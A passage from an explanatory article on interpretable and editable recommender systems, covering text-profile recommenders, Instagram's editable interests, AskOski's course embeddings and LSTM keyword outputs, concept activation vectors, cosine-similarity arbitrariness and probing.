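With α = 1 the recommendations come from the text alone, and with α = 0 the text has no influence. The table shows Recall@20, which measures how well the top twenty recommendations capture the films or books that a user went on to like. Where the researchers report results for two summary-writing models, the table shows the better result.

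| System | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque recommender alone | 0.300 | 0.515 | 0.171 |
| Text summary, never aligned with an opaque model | 0.267 | 0.465 | 0.145 |
| Counts of the user's favourite genres | 0.276 | 0.471 | 0.153 |
| Aligned system, text only (α = 1) | 0.307 | 0.483 | 0.150 |
| Aligned system, best mixture | 0.319 | 0.518 | 0.175 |

Without alignment, the summaries did slightly worse than simple genre counts, so the text carried little usable information. Alignment helped considerably. With it, recall using only text was about 6% lower than the opaque model's on Netflix, 12% lower on Goodbooks, and no lower on MovieLens. The best mixtures of the two slightly outperformed the opaque model on all three datasets, but a user who edits the text in a mixed system changes only part of what drives the recommendations.

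Penaloza and colleagues also tested edits, all of them simulated rather than made by users. When a language model rewrote summaries to swap a user's favourite and least favourite genres, the top twenty shifted accordingly, and by much more in the aligned system. Replacing just one sentence with a few words about a film's plot or themes typically moved that film up by tens of places, from a starting position between 100 and 500.

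### A reproduction in which edits left the ranking alone

Good accuracy figures don't guarantee that a recommender will respond to edits. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues proposed a system in which one language model writes a profile from a person's reviews and a second is trained to predict the person's rating of an item from that profile and the item's title. Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt the system with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and examined the effects of editing the profile (*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, 2026).

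The system at first seemed nearly as accurate as matrix factorization on Amazon film and television reviews, in a test where each system only had to rank items that the user had already chosen and reviewed. Its ranking score was 0.945, against 0.948 for matrix factorization and 0.898 for recommending whatever is most popular. Its typical error was 0.952 stars, against 0.925 for matrix factorization. Elsewhere the paper gives an error of 1.062 for what appears to be the same configuration.

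A harder test mixed one item that a user had liked with 99 that the user had never interacted with. Random ranking would place the liked item at the 50th percentile on average. The profile-based system placed it at the 54th when given titles, and at the 51st when given descriptions as well. Ranking by popularity alone placed it at the 70th, and a version of matrix factorization trained to rank items placed it at the 81st. Although the profiles were readable, the system hardly used them to match people with films.

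Mamie and van den Bergh then replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers, and had the model score 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime films, but also by 0.059 for romances, and the difference between genres was not significant. Crime films' share of the top fifty rose from 28% to 30%. Even changing the model's internal numbers directly, to resemble those of a crime fan, barely changed the ranking.

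The explanation is easiest to see in a simplified model that adds a number for the profile to a number for the film. Suppose two films contribute 3.9 and 4.0, and the profile contributes 0.1. The predictions are 4.0 and 4.1. If an edit raises the profile's contribution to 0.2, they become 4.1 and 4.2, and the second film still comes first. The real model also responded to particular combinations of profile and film. With descriptions included, these accounted for 16% of the variation in its predictions, but they didn't follow genre in any detectable way.

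Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training, in which every example pairs a person with something they chose. No example matches someone who hates horror with a horror film, so the model gets little training in recognizing that the two don't go together. They still conclude that users can steer predictions by modifying their profiles. But their measurements show only that users can raise or lower the predicted ratings overall, which does little for someone who wants different films.

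### Following "no more horror" from text to ranking

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rankings follow profile edits, using 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", with ten users for each. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote each user's profile from 50 films the user had watched. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of something, and the model scored 100 films, half of which matched the request. They measured how often a matching film ranked above a non-matching one, before and after the edit.

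On average, asking for more raised that chance by 4.8 percentage points, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7, a change the average user would struggle to notice. The ranking moved in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 topics when the edit asked for more, and for 76 when it asked for less. Asking for less of a genre lowered the chance by 6.5 points, compared with 1.7 for a content warning. "No more horror" is therefore one of the easier requests, though it can still go wrong at several points between the text and the ranking.

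The rest of the profile may contradict the edit. A paragraph that praises "dark, frightening stories" still does so after the user adds a sentence against horror. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the whole profile, requests for less had a larger effect, 3.8 points instead of 2.7. But the model sometimes refused or misunderstood, so the researchers had to drop 53 content warnings, mostly ones about prejudice, graphic imagery or mental health.

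**Embeddings may not capture negation.** One way to rank films with less computation is to turn the profile and each film's description into embeddings and recommend the films closest to the profile. With this method, asking for less of a topic made matching films 4.7 points more likely to rank above the others. A profile that mentions horror, even to reject it, ends up closer to horror films than one that never mentions it. Penaloza and colleagues had the same problem with phrases such as "less horror". They solved it by subtracting the phrase's embedding from the user's instead of adding it, but this requires another component to first recognise that the request is negative.

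**The system may be unable to identify horror films.** When Zhou and colleagues labelled each film as matching the request or not, the drop grew from 6.5 to 15.0 points for genres and from 1.7 to 17.2 for content warnings. The model could therefore mostly interpret the content-warning requests but could not identify the films they applied to. A film's description often omits details such as a dog's death. The tag-based model has a similar weakness, since it can't penalise a horror film that nobody has tagged.

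A film's score may depend on something other than the edited profile. In the system that Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt, the edit reached the model but had almost no effect on which films it scored higher. In a system such as TEARS, which combines the text profile with the user's history, the history can cancel the edit. Suppose, as a simplification, that the ratings push horror films up by 0.9 and the edited text pushes them down by 0.5. An equal mixture gives 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.2, so horror still gets a boost. If the weight on the text, α, is raised to 0.8, the result is −0.22 and horror films are pushed down.

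Zhou and colleagues found little sign that an edit wiped out what the system knew about the user's other tastes. They compared the 50 films that matched the request with one another, and did the same for the 50 that didn't. Within its group, the film the user actually watched next moved by less than four places on average.

These experiments all stop after one edit and one ranking. In a live service, the system keeps updating the profile as the user watches more, so it could easily infer the interest in horror again the following week.

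### Editing interests on Instagram

Meta has built an editable profile into Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what happens when people use it. On Instagram, users can see and change a list of their interests through features called Your Algorithm and Tune Your Explore. According to the paper, most consumer controls instead adjust topics defined by the service, the accounts someone follows or individual items.

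A language model proposes a user's interests as free-form phrases, based on their recent activity. The system looks for events in the user's history that support each phrase and discards phrases with fewer than three supporting events. It stores the user's additions and removals separately from these inferences and gives the user's edits priority until the user changes them. If a user removes horror and then watches a horror clip, the next update should not add horror back to the profile.

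In 7,261 ratings from 393 users, about 88.5% of the displayed interests were rated accurate. Of the rejected ones, 41% reflected things the person had watched without being interested in them, and 29% reflected passing interests. Users can easily correct both kinds of mistake, which are hard to avoid when a system learns from viewing. A profile that describes someone well may still be a poor basis for recommendations. *SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) mentions a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a text profile seemed to represent people and how well it worked for recommending.

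Adding an interest has a substantial effect. When someone adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, boosts their ranking and can reserve a few top positions for them. Among users who went on to watch more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of each user's new interests were followed by at least one matching video later the same day. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that switched off parts of the system for some users. Switching off all three parts reduced the share of new interests that received a match the same day by 33.5 percentage points. Removing the ranking boost lowered it by 8.7 points, removing the reserved positions by a further 11.1, and removing the dedicated search by another 13.7. The effect attributed to each part might differ if they had removed the parts in another order.

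It is less clear whether people enjoyed the results more. Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, against 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often, and spent 10% less time on them. Perhaps people ask for things they approve of more than they enjoy, or the system needs time to learn which videos about a new interest, such as painting, each person likes. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't establish whether adding interests made people enjoy their recommendations more.

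The evidence on removing an interest is thinner. In a separate randomised experiment, the researchers kept the existing filter and added a step that ranked videos lower if they were similar to a removed interest. Removed interests reappeared on the same day 11.8% less often than with the filter alone. The paper doesn't give the underlying rate, so we can't tell how often someone who removes horror would still see horror videos.

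The list also covers only part of what drives the recommendations. Guo and colleagues say that they don't expose the recommender's whole internal state, and users see only some of the interests that the system has put into words. In one evaluation, the system could match only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest it had kept. The underlying recommender can still learn from the rest, though no readable interest corresponds to them.

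## Relations between items in a vector space

The relations between items can also help explain a recommender's numbers. The numbers in an embedding give a film or course a position in a space with many dimensions, and the distances and directions between items can be meaningful even if the individual numbers aren't. For example, a course close to several statistics courses probably has something to do with statistics, even if nobody has labelled it. AskOski uses such distances to suggest alternatives to a course and to let students state which subjects they like and dislike.

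### From enrolment records to course vectors

AskOski's course embedding comes from a skip-gram model, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Pardos and colleagues treat a student's history as a sentence and each course as a word. They order the courses by semester and shuffle those within each semester, because the records don't include their order.

The model takes one course at a time and tries to predict the courses within a fixed number of places before and after it, a range called the context window. Pardos and Nam (2018), in *A Map of Knowledge*, searched for the best settings for Berkeley's courses and arrived at 229 numbers per course and a window of eight places in each direction. Berkeley students typically take four courses a semester, so the window reaches about two semesters each way.

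Every course has two vectors: v, for when it is the input, and u, for when it is a possible neighbour. The model computes the probability that course o appears near course i as

P(o | i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j · v_i)

The dot is the same operation on two lists as in matrix factorization. The rest of the formula, known as a softmax, turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1. If there were only three possible neighbours, with products of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the products would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the neighbours' probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

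Training adjusts both sets of vectors to raise the predicted probability of courses that students took near one another. Adding up thousands of terms at every step would be slow, so Pardos and Nam chose a version that contrasts each real neighbour with 15 courses drawn at random. After training, the developers discard the predictions and keep the input vectors as the embedding. Two courses with the same kinds of neighbours need similar input vectors to produce the same predictions. An honours course and its ordinary version can therefore end up close together even if no student ever takes both.

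### Checking nearness against the registrar's list

AskOski measures nearness between courses by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9), the dot product is 0.43 and the lengths are about 0.85 and 0.92, so the similarity is about 0.55. Doubling either vector would leave the similarity unchanged.

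Berkeley's registrar lists pairs of courses that overlap too much for students to earn full credit for both. Pardos and colleagues used 461 of these pairs to test the vectors. They took one course from each pair, ranked the other courses by cosine similarity to it, and recorded its partner's rank among 3,939 courses. For comparison, they repeated the test with bags of words, which represent each course by the words in its catalogue description.

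| Representation | Median rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors learned from enrolments | 18 | 148 |
| Bags of words from descriptions | 4 | 291 |

A random ordering would put the typical partner at about rank 1,970, so both methods do better than chance. The mean and median favour different methods because a few very bad results can raise the mean sharply while barely affecting the median. For example, five pairs with ranks of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 1,442 have a median of 4 and a mean of 291, while ranks of 5, 10, 18, 60 and 647 have a median of 18 and a mean of 148. Rankings based on descriptions usually put the partner near the top, but they can place it very low when a description is out of date, very short or written in another department's vocabulary. Rankings based on enrolments are less precise, but their worst errors are smaller.

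The median of 18 probably overstates the model's accuracy slightly, because Pardos and Nam had chosen its settings using equivalences from the same registrar. In their search for settings, the chosen model had a median rank of 17 on the pairs used for tuning and 31.5 on held-out pairs.

Pardos and Jiang (2019) found the same pattern when they repeated the test on 1,351 pairs in *Combating the Filter Bubble*. The basic course vectors had a median rank of 21 and a mean of 244, while the best bags of words had a median of 4 and a mean of 566. Combining bags of words with improved vectors that also took account of instructors and departments lowered the median to 3 and the mean to 132. Enrolments evidently contain information about courses that the descriptions lack.

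Students also found the neighbouring courses similar. Pardos and Jiang asked 70 undergraduates to name a favourite course and rate its ten nearest neighbours in the joined representation. On a five-point scale, agreement that the results had something in common with the favourite averaged 4.50. Agreement that a given result was unexpected averaged 2.09, and 15 of the 68 students who commented pointed out that the courses all came from one department. Allowing only one course per department made the results more surprising, but students' average interest in taking the courses fell from 3.62 to 3.00. Bags of words sometimes produced odd matches, such as foreign language courses for students whose favourite course was about programming languages. After the study, AskOski added an "Explore" page that lists five similar courses from the same department, found with the joined representation, and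 five from other departments, found with bags of words.

### Relations as differences between vectors

Subtracting one course's vector from another's gives a direction, and the same direction sometimes links other pairs of courses. At Berkeley, Mathematics 1B follows Mathematics 1A. If you take the vector for 1B, subtract 1A and add Physics 7A, the nearest course to the result is Physics 7B. The difference between the two mathematics courses seems to represent something like "the next course in the sequence".

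Pardos and Nam tested 2,256 of these analogies, covering sequences, honours and online versions, mathematical rigour and shared topics. The nearest course was the right one in 40% of them. Some misses were close, such as Chinese art minus elementary Chinese plus elementary Japanese, where the right answer, Japanese art, came second to the Italian Renaissance. In Pardos and Jiang's later test, the right answer was among the top ten for 75% of analogies with the basic course vectors, but for at most 58% with bags of words from course descriptions.

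The difference between two vectors can also show how similar courses differ. Economics 140 and 141 both teach econometrics, the statistical methods of economics, but 141 is more mathematical. The two courses nearest to the difference between their vectors were both from the mathematics department. This could give a student a useful hint about how 140 and 141 differ, although the model learned only from which students took which courses.

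### Stating likes and dislikes

The same arithmetic can place subjects in the space. AskOski represents a subject by its centroid, the average of its courses' vectors. Two public policy courses at (0.9, 0.2) and (1.1, −0.2) would put Public Policy at (1, 0). Pardos and Nam found that adding centroids often gives plausible results. For example, the sum of Business Administration and Statistics is closest to Economics. But they did not write down expected answers in advance, so these sums are illustrations rather than a test.

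Students in the 2017 trial wanted to tell the system what they liked and disliked. AskOski lets them choose a subject of interest and a subject to avoid, then scores each course:

score = distance to the disliked subject − distance to the liked subject

AskOski normalises the distances first, but the following example leaves out that step. A student likes Public Policy, at (1, 0), and dislikes Statistics, at (0, 1).

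| Course | Position | Distance to Statistics | Distance to Public Policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.06 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 | 1.20 | −0.98 |

Course A ranks first. Pardos and colleagues' demonstration uses the same two subjects and shows only courses in the economics department, some of which are close to policy and some highly statistical. The first two results are American Economic History and Global Inequality and Growth, and two of the top courses have "Policy" in their titles. When the student swaps the like and the dislike, the top four become Introduction to Mathematical Economics, Econometric Analysis, and courses in macroeconomic and microeconomic theory.

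Nobody had to rate how relevant each course was to public policy. Doing that by hand for 3,939 courses and 197 subjects would take about 776,000 ratings. The ranking is also easy to explain. The top course is first because the software computed that it lies nearer to Public Policy and further from Statistics than the others.

The only evidence that the feature works well is one example with sensible-looking results. The formula also produces some odd rankings. A course equally far from both subjects scores zero however far away it is, so a ceramics course with no connection to either would rank above course B. A course at (3, 0) would score 1.16 because it is so far from Statistics, and would beat course A despite being more than five times as far from Public Policy. Restricting the list to one department, as in the economics example, removes most such courses.

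### Finding a direction for "funny"

Subjects are easy to place because every course belongs to one. Qualities such as being funny or violent are harder to place, because there is no official list of films that have them and people disagree about which films qualify. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) looked for such qualities in a film recommender using concept activation vectors, which are directions in a model's internal space along which items have more of some named quality.

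They first trained a recommender on MovieLens ratings, without any tags. To find a direction for "violent", they compared films that a user had tagged "violent" with films that the same user had tagged with something else. A simple model learned a vector c that gave the "violent" films higher values of c · v than the others, where v is the film's embedding.

In the matrix factorization example, the jazz documentary was at (0.9, 0.1) and the war film at (−0.2, 0.7). If the direction for "violent" is (−0.2, 1), the documentary scores −0.08 and the war film 0.74. When films are compared within each user's own tags, users need to agree on which of two films is more violent, but not on how much violence makes a film "violent".

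Across 164 common tags, the directions put about 80% of these held-out pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 91% for "sci-fi" and 78% for "funny". Göpfert and colleagues also invented a tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year, which presumably has nothing to do with anyone's taste. The same method got 50.5% of those pairs right, which suggests that it finds qualities the recommender has learned from people's preferences, rather than producing a convincing direction for whatever label it is given.

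One person may use "funny" for slapstick and another for dry satire. To allow for this, the software splits users into groups, learns a direction for each group, moves each user to the group whose direction best fits their tags, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers tested it by merging tags such as "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" into a single tag, "monsters", which each user applied in only one of the three senses. Accuracy rose from 72% with one direction to 89% with several. Some of that gain comes from the extra flexibility of using several directions, since the same procedure raised accuracy on the meaningless odd-year tag from 50.5% to 59%.

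The directions agreed less well with people's explicit comparisons of films. In an existing dataset, 100 raters had judged which films were more violent, more predictable and so on than a reference film. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, directions learned from MovieLens tags scored 0.20 with one meaning per tag and 0.39 with several. The 0.39 overstates agreement, because the researchers gave each rater whichever meaning best fitted that rater's own answers. Directions learned from other raters' comparisons instead of tags scored 0.52 with one meaning.

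A named direction lets a user criticise a recommendation in ordinary words. When someone asks for "less violent", the system subtracts a multiple of the "violent" direction from the user's vector. For the jazz and chess enthusiast at (0.8, −0.3), subtracting half of (−0.2, 1) gives (0.9, −0.8). The war film's predicted score falls from −0.37 to −0.74 and the documentary's rises from 0.69 to 0.73. In tests with only simulated users, recommendations improved as the users made more of these requests. In the MovieLens simulation, each tag meant to the simulated users exactly what the system had learned, which Göpfert and colleagues admit gave the system an advantage.

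A straight direction also can't represent a taste for moderately violent films, because a user's predicted liking can only rise or fall along it. The researchers therefore looked for directions in earlier layers of the network, where a straight line can correspond to a curve in the final space. This raised accuracy slightly, to 82%. Their method still needs someone to supply the name and the examples, whereas sparse autoencoders learn directions without labels.

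### Taken together or taken instead

According to AskOski's instructions, "similar" courses may be ones that students take together or ones they take as alternatives. The skip-gram model places both kinds close together because they have similar neighbours. The difference matters to a student whose first choice is full, because the nearest course could be a good substitute or one that students normally take alongside it. The cosine between two courses doesn't distinguish these relations.

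The vectors reflect who takes a course as well as what it teaches. Some Berkeley courses, such as the one listed as both Economics C110 and Political Science C135, appear in the catalogue under two departments, with the same lectures, assignments and grading. A measure of content would make each listing the other's nearest neighbour, but economics students mostly enrol through economics and political science students through political science, so the two listings have different neighbours. In the model Pardos and Nam chose, the typical rank of one listing among the other's neighbours was 28 on the held-out sets. This is an error for a student who wants to know what courses have in common, but it may be useful to one who wants to know which courses similar students tend to take.

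### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that some models leave the angles between items undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for matrix factorization. Rotating all the lists, as in the jazz and chess example, leaves the angles alone as well as the predictions. Stretching is different. Multiply the second number of every film by ten and divide the second number of every user by ten:

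| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (0.8, −0.3) | (0.8, −0.03) |
| Jazz documentary | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 1) |
| War film | (−0.2, 0.7) | (−0.2, 7) |
| Predicted scores for the two films | 0.69 and −0.37 | 0.69 and −0.37 |
| Cosine similarity of the two films | −0.17 | 0.72 |

The recommendations are identical, but two films that seemed slightly opposed now look very much alike.

In general, let the rows of U be the user vectors and the rows of V the item vectors, so that the predictions are UVᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

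(UD)(D⁻¹Vᵀ) = UVᵀ

so UD and VD⁻¹ predict exactly what U and V do. The products between items, however, change from VVᵀ to VD⁻²Vᵀ. D doesn't cancel out, and dividing by the vectors' lengths afterwards doesn't remove it. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes every item's similarity to every other item exactly zero.

Whether D is free depends on how the model is trained. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers, to stop the model fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, as in one common method, every D is equally good and the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to each matrix separately, it rules out solutions like the stretched one above, whose film vectors are very long. The vectors can then only be rotated, which doesn't change the cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether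 these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that different choices of D gave very different results for which items were alike.

Skip-gram models have the same weakness. Carrington, Bharath and Preston had already pointed out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) that the skip-gram training objective depends only on products between input and context vectors. A wider family of transformations than stretching can therefore change the cosines without changing the objective. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification* (2018) reaches the same conclusion. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) makes the solution unique by fixing some of the context vectors in advance. This allows fair comparisons between training runs,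 but it doesn't make the angles meaningful, because the choice of fixed vectors is arbitrary.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the mathematics is correct but the problem comes from how the models are trained. Keeping every item vector at length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch, because stretching would change the lengths. Shortening the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem, because the stretching has already distorted their directions. Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for recommenders trained on ordinary dot products, which is the case that matters here. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should prefer measurements that such transformations don't change.

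AskOski's similarities are still informative despite these results, since a median rank of 18 out of 3,939 is far better than arbitrary angles would produce. The reason to trust them is their agreement with the registrar's list, because a distorted version would have met the training objective equally well. A company that computes cosines from its own recommender without such an outside check has much less reason to trust them. AskOski's preference score has the same problem, since stretching changes distances too. Concept activation vectors are safer when the software ranks films by the product c · v, because if the embedding is stretched, a newly learned direction can shrink to match and leave the order of the films unchanged.

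### A readable space beside an unreadable ranker

AskOski's personal suggestions come from the recurrent network, not from the course vectors. A student can find out that a suggested course lies close to Public Policy, but the network did not use that distance to choose the course. Giving the distance as the reason for the suggestion would be a justification in Balog and colleagues' sense.

When a student states a subject preference and leaves the personalised ordering on, AskOski combines the two models by adding the network's predicted probability to the score as a third term. The student can follow the two distances, but a course's rank may depend mainly on the predicted probability, and the map of courses does not show how the network calculated it.

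The film recommender that Göpfert and colleagues studied uses its item vectors to rank films, so a direction for "violent" is at least part of the ranking model. In AskOski, an equivalent direction would have to come from the recurrent network's hidden state.

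## Keywords read from a recurrent network's hidden state

Pardos and colleagues made the hidden state of AskOski's recurrent network partly readable by training the network to predict both courses and the words in course descriptions. This gives each student a short list of keywords. Nobody has named any directions in the hidden state itself. Whether the keywords explain the suggestions depends on how the network turns a student's history into a ranking.

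### From past semesters to next semester's courses

The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that can keep some information for many steps and discard the rest. Each step is one semester. The input at each step is a list of 9,714 numbers, one per course, with a 1 for each course the student took that semester and a 0 for every other course. The courses within a semester don't need to be in any order.

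The LSTM carries two lists of 256 numbers from one semester to the next: a memory, C, and the hidden state, h. At each step it calculates three lists of "gates", whose values lie between 0 and 1, from the new courses and the previous hidden state. It also calculates a list of candidate values, C̃, between −1 and 1. The update is

C_t = forget gate × C_{t−1} + input gate × C̃_t

h_t = output gate × tanh(C_t)

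where the multiplication goes position by position and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose one position in the memory holds 0.8. If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate −0.6, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.42. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state at that position is 0.7 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.28. If the input gate had been near 0, the new semester would have added almost nothing to the memory. This lets the network learn to disregard courses that don't help to predict later ones. In early trials, simpler recurrent networks without gates did no better than the LSTM and sometimes did worse.

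To recommend courses, the network multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights for each course, adds contributions from the student's major, type of entry and latest grade average, and applies a softmax to give every course a probability. AskOski then drops the courses that Berkeley isn't offering next semester and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

The table adds two simpler methods to the autumn 2016 comparison with popularity within the major. It also shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct course. This average would be 0.5 if the first correct course were always second.

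| Method | Recall@10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 256 numbers in its hidden state | 34.59% | 0.501 |
| Most popular courses within the student's major | 23.45% | 0.295 |
| Lookup table of what usually follows a short sequence of courses | 15.24% | 0.309 |
| Most popular courses overall | 8.08% | 0.081 |

A recall of 34.59% means that, for a student taking the typical four courses, the top ten recommendations include about 1.4 of them. The network did best in the College of Chemistry, where it predicted about half of students' enrolments. It would recommend the same courses to all new freshmen, because they have no course history or declared major.

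### A second output for words

In addition to the softmax over courses, Pardos and colleagues added an auxiliary output that uses the hidden state to give a probability to each word in the course catalogue. The target is a bag of words covering all of a student's courses in a semester. A word gets a 1 if it occurs in any of the descriptions of those courses and a 0 if it doesn't. In the version they had used to compare courses, the vocabulary contained 9,102 words after they reduced words to their stems and removed punctuation, very common function words and the 15 most frequent remaining words, such as "students" and "course".

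The model uses a softmax for the words too, so they share a total probability of 1. With a separate yes-or-no prediction for each word, the model would have looked far more accurate than it was. If a semester's descriptions contain 150 different words, a model that answers "no" to every word is right more than 98% of the time.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = course loss + weight × word loss

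Each loss adds up −log(probability) over the courses or words that were present. The word loss will usually be much larger, because a semester contains many more words than courses. In an invented example, four courses with a probability of 0.1 each give a course loss of about 9.2, while 150 words with a probability of 0.01 each give a word loss of about 691. Without weighting, training would mostly improve the word predictions. A weight of 1/75 on the word loss would make the two equal. Pardos and colleagues adjusted the weight until the two losses were of the same order of magnitude, but don't report its value.

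The extra task didn't harm the recommendations. Recall@10 for autumn 2016 rose by an insignificant margin. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to add readable output to a working recommender, but it doesn't establish that the recommendations depend on the words. Accuracy would also hold steady if the network's 256 numbers had room for information that only the word output uses.

The paper describes the target semester in two ways. The method description refers to the courses a student took "that semester", while the summary of contributions refers to "the predicted semester". If the first is right, the network receives a semester's courses and predicts the words in those courses' descriptions, which a program could look up without a neural network. The keywords would then mainly summarize what the student has just studied. If the second is right, the keywords are a forecast of what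 the student will study next, which is closer to a belief about the student's interests.

The published keywords differ between students as early as the first autumn, so the network must already have processed some courses by then. Otherwise, its predictions for new freshmen would be identical. But the keywords could describe either those autumn courses or the ones likely to follow in spring.

### Three students' keywords

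Pardos and colleagues picked one student at random from each of three majors and recorded the five most probable words in each semester. These are the words for the first three autumns:

| Major | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Science | major, read, write, requirement, discuss | language, introduction, science, structure, logic | relation, symbol, problem, cognition, psychology |
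| Economics | first, equation, differentiate, order, application | determinant, allocation, space, application, resource | analysis, economics, application, estimation, introduction |
| Chemistry | radioactive, equivalent, emphasis, science, kinetics | chemical, application, mechanics, physics, introduction | molecular, mechanics, kinetics, structure, emphasis |

Some of these lists are informative. The cognitive scientist seems to move from general reading and writing courses to language and logic, and then to psychology. The economist starts with mathematics and reaches economics by the third year.

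A student would learn very little from other words. Across the four autumns, "application" appears five times among the 60 entries and "introduction" four times. The cognitive scientist's first list contains "major" and "requirement", which sound more like administrative text than a subject. In the fourth year, the chemist's words are "design", "computation", "application", "principle" and "logic", which could just as easily describe an engineer.

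Generic words rank highest because the network learns to give high probabilities to words that occur in many descriptions, so "introduction" is probable for almost any student. Ranking words by how much more probable they are for this student than for the average student would favour distinctive ones. If "introduction" has a probability of 0.03 for both, its ratio is 1. If "kinetics" has a probability of 0.01 for a chemistry student and 0.0005 on average, its ratio is 20, so it would rank above "introduction" despite being less probable.

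A bag of words also breaks up phrases. The economist's "first", "order", "equation" and "differentiate" probably come from descriptions of first-order differential equations, but a student who saw "first" and "order" in a list might not guess that.

Three students are enough to illustrate the method, but not to measure how often the keywords make sense. Pardos and colleagues didn't report how accurately the network predicted the words or show these keywords to students. Researchers have since tested keyword lists with students, but those lists came from other methods.

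### Keywords the recommender may ignore

Even sensible keywords may have little to do with the recommendations. Both outputs use the same hidden state, but each has its own weights, so they can use different parts of it.

In this example, the hidden state has two numbers, (1, 0.5), and the vocabulary has three words. Each word's score is the dot product of its weights and the hidden state, and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities. The last column shows the effect of raising the second number from 0.5 to 2.

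| Word | Weights | Score at (1, 0.5) | Probability at (1, 0.5) | Probability at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logic | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| market | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| molecule | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Suppose there are two courses, symbolic logic with weights (1.5, 0) and microeconomics with weights (0.5, 0). Both have a weight of zero on the second number, so their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 in either case. A student would see the top keyword change from "logic" to "market" while the recommendations stayed the same.

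A real network is unlikely to ignore an interest in markets completely, because that interest helps predict which courses someone will take. Partly ignoring an interest is more plausible. For example, a student who has just completed a language requirement will have taken courses whose descriptions are full of words such as "grammar" and "conversation", so a word output trained on those courses should rank these words highly. But students who have met the requirement may rarely take another language course, and the course output may have learned to recommend something else. The keywords would then describe her past courses accurately but mislead her about why she was given her recommendations.

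Conversely, the student's major, entry type and grades enter the calculation after the hidden state, so they can change the recommendations without changing a keyword list that comes from the hidden state alone. In AskOski this matters little for the major, since leaving it out barely changed accuracy.

Mamie and van den Bergh pushed a user's hidden state in their film recommender towards that of a crime fan. A small model that read the hidden state had given the user a 6.4% probability of being a crime fan, and after the push it gave 100%. This rise was partly built in, because the researchers pushed along almost the same direction that the small model used. The more important result is that the average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Anyone who relied on the small model's output would have been badly wrong about what the user was going to see.

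This also limits what students could do with the keywords. AskOski offers no way to edit them. A designer might try to let a student delete "market" by subtracting the word's weights from the hidden state, much as a film recommender can subtract a direction for "violent". In the toy example, subtracting (0, 2) from (1, 2) gives (1, 0), and the probability of "market" falls from 0.84 to 0.11. The word drops from the top of the list, but both courses keep their previous probabilities, so the student's edit would correct the description without changing the recommendations.

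The keywords also lack the kind of evidence that Kay wanted Jane's newspaper to show. A student who sees "politics" among her keywords can't find out which course it came from, or whether it came from what students with similar histories went on to study.

### What research on probes adds

Researchers who study language models train probes, small models that predict a readable property from a network's hidden state, and have long studied what a probe's success means. AskOski's word output is similar to a probe. However, researchers normally train a probe after the network is finished and leave the network unchanged, whereas AskOski's word output is part of the training and alters the hidden state. Good word predictions are therefore weak evidence of what the hidden state of the original recommender, trained on courses alone, encoded about students.

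A probe can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal numbers of the language model ELMo. For a control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels were random, a probe could get them right only by memorising which label went with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

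| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
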